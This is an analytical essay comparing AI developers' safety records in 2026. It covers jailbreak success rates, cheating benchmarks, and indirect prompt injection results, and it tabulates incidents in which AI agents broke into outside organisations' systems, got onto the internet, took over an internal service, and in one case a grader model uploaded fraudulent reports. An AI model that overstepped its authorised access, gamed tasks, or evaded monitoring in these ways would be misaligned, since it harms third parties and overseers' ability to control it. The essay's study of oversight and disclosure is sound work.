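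The results only partly agree with the *AI Safety Index*. Its reviewers gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and a C+ for risk assessment, but Google's model was at least 46 times cheaper to break. Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may explain some of the gap. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, has results for newer models. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. Google was still behind, but attempts against its model succeeded only about two to four times as often.

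Even a 1.4 percent success rate could be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding with 50 attempts against Astra or 12 against Neon. In practice, a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so repeated attempts help less than this.

According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and put each one five times to 15 open-weight models. The models could use software tools but had no connection to the internet. They complied in about 15 percent of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 percent for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

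A user who tried each request up to five times could get MiniMax's model to comply with 68.3 percent of them. If the tries had been independent, the figure would have been about 95 percent, so the model consistently refused many requests. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model refused only after it had already taken an action, which makes the refusals less reassuring.

Arena's figures are for models as their developers released them, so a model with a low compliance rate is protected mainly against misuse by people who lack the skill or patience to retrain it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that tries to account for the difference between open and closed models. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters those services use, but it tests open-weight models without separate safety filters because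 an attacker would leave them off.

That index combines five tests and covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and, so that it can't win by refusing everything, for answering harmless ones about similar subjects. Refusals carry more weight. This scoring is sensible for someone choosing a product, but it can lower a careful developer's score. A developer that blocks most virology questions because it can't reliably tell students from terrorists makes its model less capable in order to make it safer, and loses points for refusing the students' questions.

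Government tests of Chinese models have mostly measured capability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The evaluation doesn't show whether American models would have refused, because the two institutes had switched off those models' external safeguards to measure their capabilities.

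A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the second-lowest compliance rate in Arena's test, at 8.4 percent. Moonshot may have improved its safeguards between July and December. Models may also recognise a scam in an ordinary conversation more easily than they recognise a specialist's exploit work as an attack.

### Testing what agents do unprompted

Jailbreak tests concern misuse. The nearest equivalents for loss of control measure how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by finding a hidden answer key. An agent that cheats is pursuing something its developer didn't intend, though on a small scale.

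Two tests of how often models cheat give very different figures. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 percent probability of cheating and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. DeepSeek and Gemini were at 75 percent and Grok at 78 percent. In Gray Swan's test of 20 models in 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another new Google model, in 18.6 percent. The highest rate in that test was 62.8 percent, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

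A company's models can evidently look honest or dishonest depending on the version and on how tempting the scenarios are, so neither test supports a claim like "Google's AI cheats three-quarters of the time". Comparing models on the same test is more useful, but a model that hides its cheating well could get the same score as one that rarely cheats. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them.

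Agents can also do harm when a third party hijacks them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Whitehead reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 94.3 percent of the time against the least resistant. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian 2026) describes an earlier contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model.

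### How wide the spread is

The evidence is most consistent for the most and least careful developers. xAI got an F from the reviewers, tied for the lowest transparency score, and had the safeguards that were cheapest to break and the highest cheating rate on CheatBench. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the index, one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break, and the lowest cheating rate. The order of the developers in between depends on the measure. Google DeepMind has fairly good policies but did poorly in several tests of its models, while Meta got a D+ from the reviewers but came second on CheatBench.

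The leading developers differ a great deal in their safeguards against misuse. The difference doesn't come from a lack of knowledge, since according to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The best safeguards required more than a year of steady investment.

The gap between developers may be much narrower for loss of control. The best grade for existential safety is a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. The reviewers doubted even the leaders' main research directions, such as reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, because noticing a problem doesn't prevent it. If nobody yet knows how to control much more capable AI, Anthropic's extra research may reduce the risk only slightly for now, though it could eventually lead to a way to do so.

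### Careful by whose standards?

A company can be more careful than xAI and still not be careful by the standards of other dangerous industries. American and European regulators require an airliner's manufacturer to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which they interpret as roughly one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single fault could cause such a failure. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

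In the earlier example, each of the ten developers had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, or about one in 500 a year. That is twenty times the nuclear benchmark. A reactor core can also melt without killing anyone, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas a catastrophe by definition does enormous harm.

The 2 percent figure is hypothetical, and the real one for Anthropic or OpenAI could be far lower. But no developer has shown that it is, and most don't try to in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

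Independent control is also much weaker than in aviation, where a regulator must approve a new aircraft design before it can carry passengers. At OpenAI, the leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it remains unclear which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Anthropic has promised third-party audits, which is closer to normal practice in other industries, but a company that arranges its own audits can also cancel them. Governments do sometimes intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, but it did so under an export-control directive and after the public already had access.

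Aviation rules rest on a century of crashes and a good understanding of why aircraft fail, and the first aircraft would have failed today's tests. AI developers have no comparable record to calculate from. Most failures of present-day chatbots do little harm, so a lower standard may well be reasonable for them. But aviation rules become stricter as the possible harm increases. They allow a fault that only gives the crew extra work to happen far more often than one that kills everybody on board. By that reasoning, a system able to cause a catastrophe would need stronger evidence of safety than an airliner does, and so far even the developers with the best grades have much weaker evidence.

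## How promptly do developers act when something goes wrong?

No precaution works every time, so developers also have to notice failures and respond to them. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests without being asked to. When OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the best-known of these break-ins, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. But developers often took weeks or months to notice an incident, and OpenAI sometimes took several more weeks to tell the people affected.

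Promptness covers four intervals:

- *Event to detection*: how long it takes someone at the developer to notice.
- *Detection to action*: how long the developer then takes to stop what is going wrong.
- *Detection to disclosure*: how long it takes to tell the people affected, and the public.
- *Disclosure to lasting repair*: how long it takes until the same kind of failure can't easily happen again.

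### Seven incidents

The last column of the table counts the days from the start of each incident until the developer told the victim or the public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told outsiders | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach outside organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At least 91 |
| Google's Gemini enters companies' systems during a test | May | By about 19 September | About 19 September | About 110 or more |
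| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 110 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 9 |
| Incident at Meta | Before 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August | – |
| OpenAI research model gets onto the internet during training | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | 5 |

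The table gives the date of public disclosure for Anthropic, Google, Meta and the cryptocurrency case, but the people affected may have heard earlier. Google confirmed its incident only after a press report. According to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian regional news page on bzh.life, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies.

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 83 days after the Medicare portal breach, with both dates in Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email.

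### From event to detection

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but didn't know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they compared findings with Hugging Face and learned that both companies were investigating the same stolen credentials.

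By that account, OpenAI took eight days to detect an attack that began on 11 July. But some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to.
- On 27 June an alert led responders to unusual activity by agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
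- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. On 8 July agents were on the internet again.

The managers handling the problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message board, or didn't realise how much it mattered, so the date of detection depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July. That was about a day after the alert that started its investigation, but 23 days after the June alert and roughly eight weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier warnings as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

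OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning during much of their training, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI refined its monitors with hindsight. The events of 27 June also show that an alert doesn't help much if the person who receives it decides to let the test continue.

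OpenAI found the Medicare breach only through a later review of billions of past test and training runs. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got past the blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

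By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another AI model, which was grading the agent's work at the time, marked some of the responses incorrect and others correct but didn't consistently flag how the agent had got the data.

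### From detection to action

Once OpenAI understood what had happened at Hugging Face, it stopped the tests within hours and removed the agents' access. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring raising a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The Hugging Face break-in unfolded over three days, so a pause within an hour could have prevented most of it. The rule also makes pausing the default, whereas in June responders needed a reason to stop the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts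 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. A company in a hurry might forgo monitoring for that reason.

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company acknowledges that the pause it described "did not halt all research".

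The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Training resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, so the pause would have started on the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September but didn't announce the resumption until 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted.

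Eleven days is probably too short to find out why a model behaves badly, though it may be enough to fix known security flaws. METR has called for independent investigators to trace such incidents to the training that caused them and to check whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

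On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by November Gray Swan had test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the setback to the product line seems to have been short. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August.

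These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, which is some evidence of care. But they came after the harm was done, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

### From detection to disclosure

The Hugging Face case is the best example of quick disclosure, but OpenAI had little choice because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and found traces of OpenAI in its own records. OpenAI took longer when nobody outside the company was looking. It emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

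The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets shorter deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Medicare breach happened outside the EU and may not have been serious enough to require a report, but a 29-day delay would have missed both deadlines. The reports go to the authorities, so a developer can meet the deadlines without telling the public.

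OpenAI's agents also made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. The company knew for weeks but said nothing until Reuters reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI later said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described. OpenAI had treated such behaviour as a research question, to be written up in papers and system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Reporting incidents this way can delay disclosure for months, until the next model launch.

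On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting rogue AI incidents and disclosed six new cases. It had discovered them between 25 May and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so the delays ranged from 38 to 114 days. Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident and ask for it to be made public, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Cases that affect other organisations follow a slower process, with an initial notice as soon as possible.

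There are good reasons for some of this delay. If a developer describes a flaw in somebody else's website before the owner has fixed it, attackers may exploit it. In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. None of this justifies a delay in telling the owner, who can't fix a flaw without knowing about it.

### From disclosure to lasting repair

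The Australian government was slow to act on OpenAI's warning. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it until the following afternoon. Services Australia, the agency responsible, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long and had used a public mailbox. A direct call to the agency's security team might have saved several days, but 83 days had already been lost.

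Some repairs fail because they close only the route that an agent has already used. OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July closed the known routes, but agents found another by 8 July. OpenAI made far more extensive changes after the Hugging Face attack, yet a research model reached the internet again in September.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult one. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version, so anyone using the old one remained exposed for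 months.

Five days after training resumed, an AI model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this within ten days, much faster than it had disclosed most of the summer's incidents. That may be a real improvement, but a list compiled in mid-October could only include October incidents that OpenAI had found quickly.

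On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

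### Testing before release

Incidents are rare compared with product launches, so routine conduct also helps show how promptly developers act. The best-documented examples are from 2025 and may not reflect current practice. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up known tests, but it may not save much time for testers who don't yet know what to look for.

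Safety reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document on 16 April, 22 days later. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its safety document is dated 20 August, 42 days later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When a report comes late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model. The tests themselves may still have been finished before release, since a company may take weeks to write up the results.

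### What silence means

Developers that look harder for incidents find more, and those that disclose more appear to have more. OpenAI's reputation worsened between July and October as its list of incidents grew, although most of them had happened before July. Its review of old records has led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, whereas a company that never did such a review would have had nothing to report.

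Suppose half of all developers had a serious incident last year. One developer monitors its systems well, so it would have found and disclosed an incident with a probability of 90 percent. Another barely looks, and its probability is 10 percent. Neither has reported anything. The chance that the first had an incident is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9 percent.

For the second, it is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 percent.

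The first developer's silence is good evidence that nothing happened, while the second's is hardly evidence at all. Willingness to disclose matters as much as monitoring. If the first developer found 90 percent of its incidents but published only half of those, there would still be a 35 percent chance that it had had an incident when it reported none.

Disclosure can also hurt the developer. OpenAI's incidents have led 15 US states to demand that evidence be preserved, and Australia's government to consider whether the company committed a crime. Such scrutiny may be deserved, but a developer that doesn't look for incidents is less likely to face it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave OpenAI credit for pausing internal use of an earlier model to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail (thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*), though he thought its models'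 underlying faults remained. If critics and regulators treat companies that report their own failures no better than those that hide them, companies have a reason to stop looking for them.

This bias has less effect on incidents that outsiders discover. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, researchers documented the edits to the German wiki, and the press forced Google's confirmation. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Such discoveries make silence riskier for developers, because someone else may reveal the incident. But outsiders mostly notice agents that leave visible traces on the internet, and are unlikely to see misbehaviour that stays inside a company's own systems. The developer of an open-weight model may also not see what its model does on other people's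 computers.

Independent investigations would help, but so far they have been small. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate a plane crash without the airline's permission.

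Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in the *AI Safety Index*, but each had at least one incident that took about three months or longer to become public. The best developers can evidently stop a test within hours of recognising a problem, but they can also miss a problem for months. None of the incidents in the table involves xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer. Those companies may have had fewer incidents, perhaps because their agents are less capable, or just as many without noticing or reporting them.

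## Are the least careful developers too far behind to matter?

Among the nine companies in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the more careful ones also tended to have more capable models. If careless developers usually trail, a careful one will see each new danger first, and everyone else will have some time to prepare. But the pattern has large exceptions. xAI, which got an F for safety, had the third-best model of the nine that month, and by the start of September it had caught up with OpenAI. Even if the more careful companies always had the more capable models, that would show only who reaches a danger first, not how soon the others follow.

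### The reassuring view

Safety and capability both take money, computation and skilled people. The best safeguards against misuse took more than a year of steady investment, and OpenAI's monitoring of its agents adds about a fifth to the computation needed to run them. A company short of chips has to take that computation from a supply already too small for it to catch up, while a richer company can pay for it and still lead.

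This is roughly what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new guardrails and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed a request to an older model when the request looked unsafe. Older models produced about 4 percent of its output in the tests, but Artificial Analysis (2026) still gave Fable 5.1 the highest score it had ever measured.

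There are other reasons to expect care and capability to go together. Researchers who worry about catastrophe can choose where to work, and many will avoid a company that doesn't share their concern. Large companies have more to lose from a scandal. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that fakes its results.

If all this is right, dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a company that is looking for them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and OpenAI limited access to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A careless developer with the same model might have sold it to anyone.

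### Does cutting corners pay?

The If Anyone Builds It website argues that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down flaws they knew about in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries and still are. The website argues that they cut corners under pressure to sell high-performance products sooner and more cheaply than their rivals.

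These cases show that a careless company can stay near the top, but not that carelessness usually helps. Both companies were already very large, and we remember them partly because they survived. OceanGate declined to have its submersible independently certified, and it suspended operations within weeks of the 2023 implosion that killed all five people on board. To find out how often carelessness helps, we would need a sample of careful and careless companies chosen before anyone knew how they would fare.

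The website's claim that neither company is obviously less competitive for having cut corners is more convincing for Volkswagen than for Boeing. Volkswagen became the world's largest carmaker by sales in 2016, the year after regulators exposed its emissions cheating. Boeing fell behind Airbus in deliveries in 2019, when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and was still behind five years later.

The timing of the penalties supports the website better. Volkswagen sold cars for about seven years before it was caught, and the 737 MAX carried passengers for well over a year before the first crash. If a careless AI developer stays competitive until its system causes a catastrophe, the market will punish it too late to prevent the harm. Customers may not punish it much beforehand either. The website's AI example is a July 2025 headline reporting that xAI had won a US Department of Defense contract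 while its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler.

The reassuring view and the website's reply can both be true, because the first compares different companies and the second concerns what a single company gains by changing its behaviour. Suppose a careful leader has a budget of 100 and spends 20 percent of it on safety, leaving 80 for capability. A careless rival with a budget of 50 spends 1 percent on safety, leaving 49.5 for capability. If it were as careful as the leader, it would have only 40. Spending less on safety therefore gives the rival almost a quarter more for capability, but still far less than the leader has. It would outspend the leader on capability only if its budget were above 80/0.99, or about 81.

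The danger comes from a developer that is both careless and almost as well resourced as the leader. Of the nine graded developers, xAI comes closest to this. It was the first to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a lack of computing power can't explain its low grade.

### The grades beside the capability scores

We can check the reassuring view by ranking the nine companies by care and by capability. The safety scores below were published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which lists every company that had a model scoring above 50 on 17 July. The four companies not listed must rank sixth to ninth, but the article doesn't give their order.

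| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 59 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 50 or less | 6 to 9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 51 | 4.5 (tied) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 51 | 4.5 (tied) |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 50 or less | 6 to 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 54 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 50 or less | 6 to 9 |
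| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 50 or less | 6 to 9 |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

If the last four companies rank in the same order on capability as on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 26.5 and the correlation is 0.78. If they rank in the opposite order, the sum is 66.5 and the correlation is about 0.45. The true correlation is between these values, so it is positive but could be strong or fairly weak.

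Nine companies are too few to settle much. If care and capability were unrelated, a correlation of 0.45 or more would still occur by chance about one time in nine, but one of 0.78 or more only about one time in a hundred. Even these odds assume that the nine companies are independent cases, when three of them operate under the same Chinese regulations.

The result also depends heavily on which companies we include:

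- On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. The safety index covers all of these except Moonshot, and the correlation for those six is 0.60. Leaving out Google raises it to 0.90.
- On version 4.3 of the same capability index, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic and OpenAI 53 each, Meta 48, Alibaba's best open-weight model 40 and DeepSeek 36. The Code, a newsletter, adds 44 for Z.ai. These six give a correlation of 0.99, but they exclude both Google and xAI, the two companies that fit the pattern worst in July.

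The safety index doesn't grade Moonshot, which had the third-best model in the world in July. If the reviewers had ranked it last, the correlation for July would have been between 0.26 and 0.50.

### Is it really care that goes with capability?

Some of the correlation may come from how the index measures care. A rich company can employ people to write safety frameworks and answer surveys, so it may get a better grade than a small company whose models are no more dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complained that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The penalty may be unfair to Mistral as a supplier to businesses, but an attacker who downloads the model won't add those controls.

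Results are mixed on measures that depend less on paperwork. Whitehead reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in Gray Swan's tests of how often agents cheat. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs. This fits the reassuring view, although a more capable model may cheat less simply because it can do the task honestly. Google's results again fit that view badly. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8 percent of runs, while two of its Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions.

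The pattern largely disappears for transparency. IBM, which isn't near the frontier, came out far ahead, and Exame reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle of the ranking. xAI was at the bottom of this ranking too. Transparency is only a small part of being careful, but it affects how much warning the rest of the world gets when a leading developer discovers a danger.

The capability scores combine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a model that scores well isn't necessarily the best at helping someone make a weapon.

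Harder tests strengthen the case that the least careful developers are too far behind to matter. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, and the 12-point figure counts a Moonshot model as open-weight although its weights hadn't yet been released. The best models that people could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a lesser Anthropic model, at 36. Some of the apparent catching-up in the summer may therefore have reflected familiarity with public tests.

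### Arriving later

A rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart developers are. It could be almost perfect even if every careless developer were only one month behind every careful one.

A longer lag doesn't reduce the risk much by itself, and nearly all its value depends on how defenders use the extra time. Suppose a careless developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it has a dangerous system. Over ten years, the risk is 11.3 percent. If the developer gets the system seven months later, it has the system for 113 months instead of 120, and the risk by the end of the same ten years is 10.7 percent.

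The leader also faces each danger before anyone has experience with it. Suppose a new capability carries a 4 percent risk for a developer that takes no precautions. The leader's general precautions halve this to 2 percent, and it learns which specific measures work. If those measures cut the original risk by three-quarters, a less careful follower that only copied them would face a 1 percent risk. The careful leader would then be more dangerous than the follower. If the follower copied nothing, its risk would stay at 4 percent, and the leader's discoveries would protect only the leader. Developers with relatively good safety grades can still cause incidents. OpenAI had the second-best grade in July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face.

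A lead over less careful developers also doesn't make AI safe if the leader isn't careful enough. The If Anyone Builds It website says that observers grade Anthropic "on a curve", and points out that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. That estimate covers AI in general, not just Anthropic's systems, but someone who accepts it can't take much comfort from Anthropic being ahead of xAI.

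### How quickly the order changes

The reassuring view depends on careful developers staying ahead, but neither the safety ranking nor the capability ranking is stable. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's models were improving over the same period, and Grok 4.5 put xAI ahead of Meta and Z.ai in capability five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June.

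Leads can also shrink quickly. Only two companies had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index in early June, but six did by mid-July, and Anthropic's lead over the next company had fallen from four points to one. Google wasn't among the six, but by November it had taken first place with Gemini 4 Carbon. It then lost first place to Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it third, behind OpenAI. That put the top three for capability in the same order as in the July safety grades. But if Google could go from outside the top six to first in four months, a careless company with similar resources might do the same.

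The leaders may also respond to a close rival by becoming less careful. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewer Stuart Russell says that the race has become "more extreme" and that companies have retreated from earlier promises about safe release. If leaders stay ahead by giving up precautions, the risk can grow even while the capability ranking looks reassuring.

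### What would prove the reassuring view wrong

A developer with a low safety grade has already taken the lead. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 reached first place on Artificial Analysis's index. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for safety that month. On 1 September 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's best model. OpenAI began to release a stronger model two days later.

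So careless developers do sometimes lead. They may still trail most of the time, and a lead of a few weeks on a general index needn't involve any dangerous capability. There would be much stronger evidence against the view that they are too far behind to matter if a company with a D or an F stayed ahead for several months on private tests, or was the first to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In the second case, even a day's lead could matter, because no more careful developer would have seen the danger beforehand.

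## Does a careless rival justify going ahead?

If a careless developer is only a few months behind, a careful one may decide that slowing down would merely hand over the lead. Anthropic has justified its existence this way. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, it calls its work on AI "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument can be sound, but only if the careful developer also lowers the rival's risk by more than it adds itself, which is harder if its progress speeds the rival up. Companies have also used similar reasoning to weaken their promises to pause, so the least careful company can make the others less careful too.

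### The replacement argument

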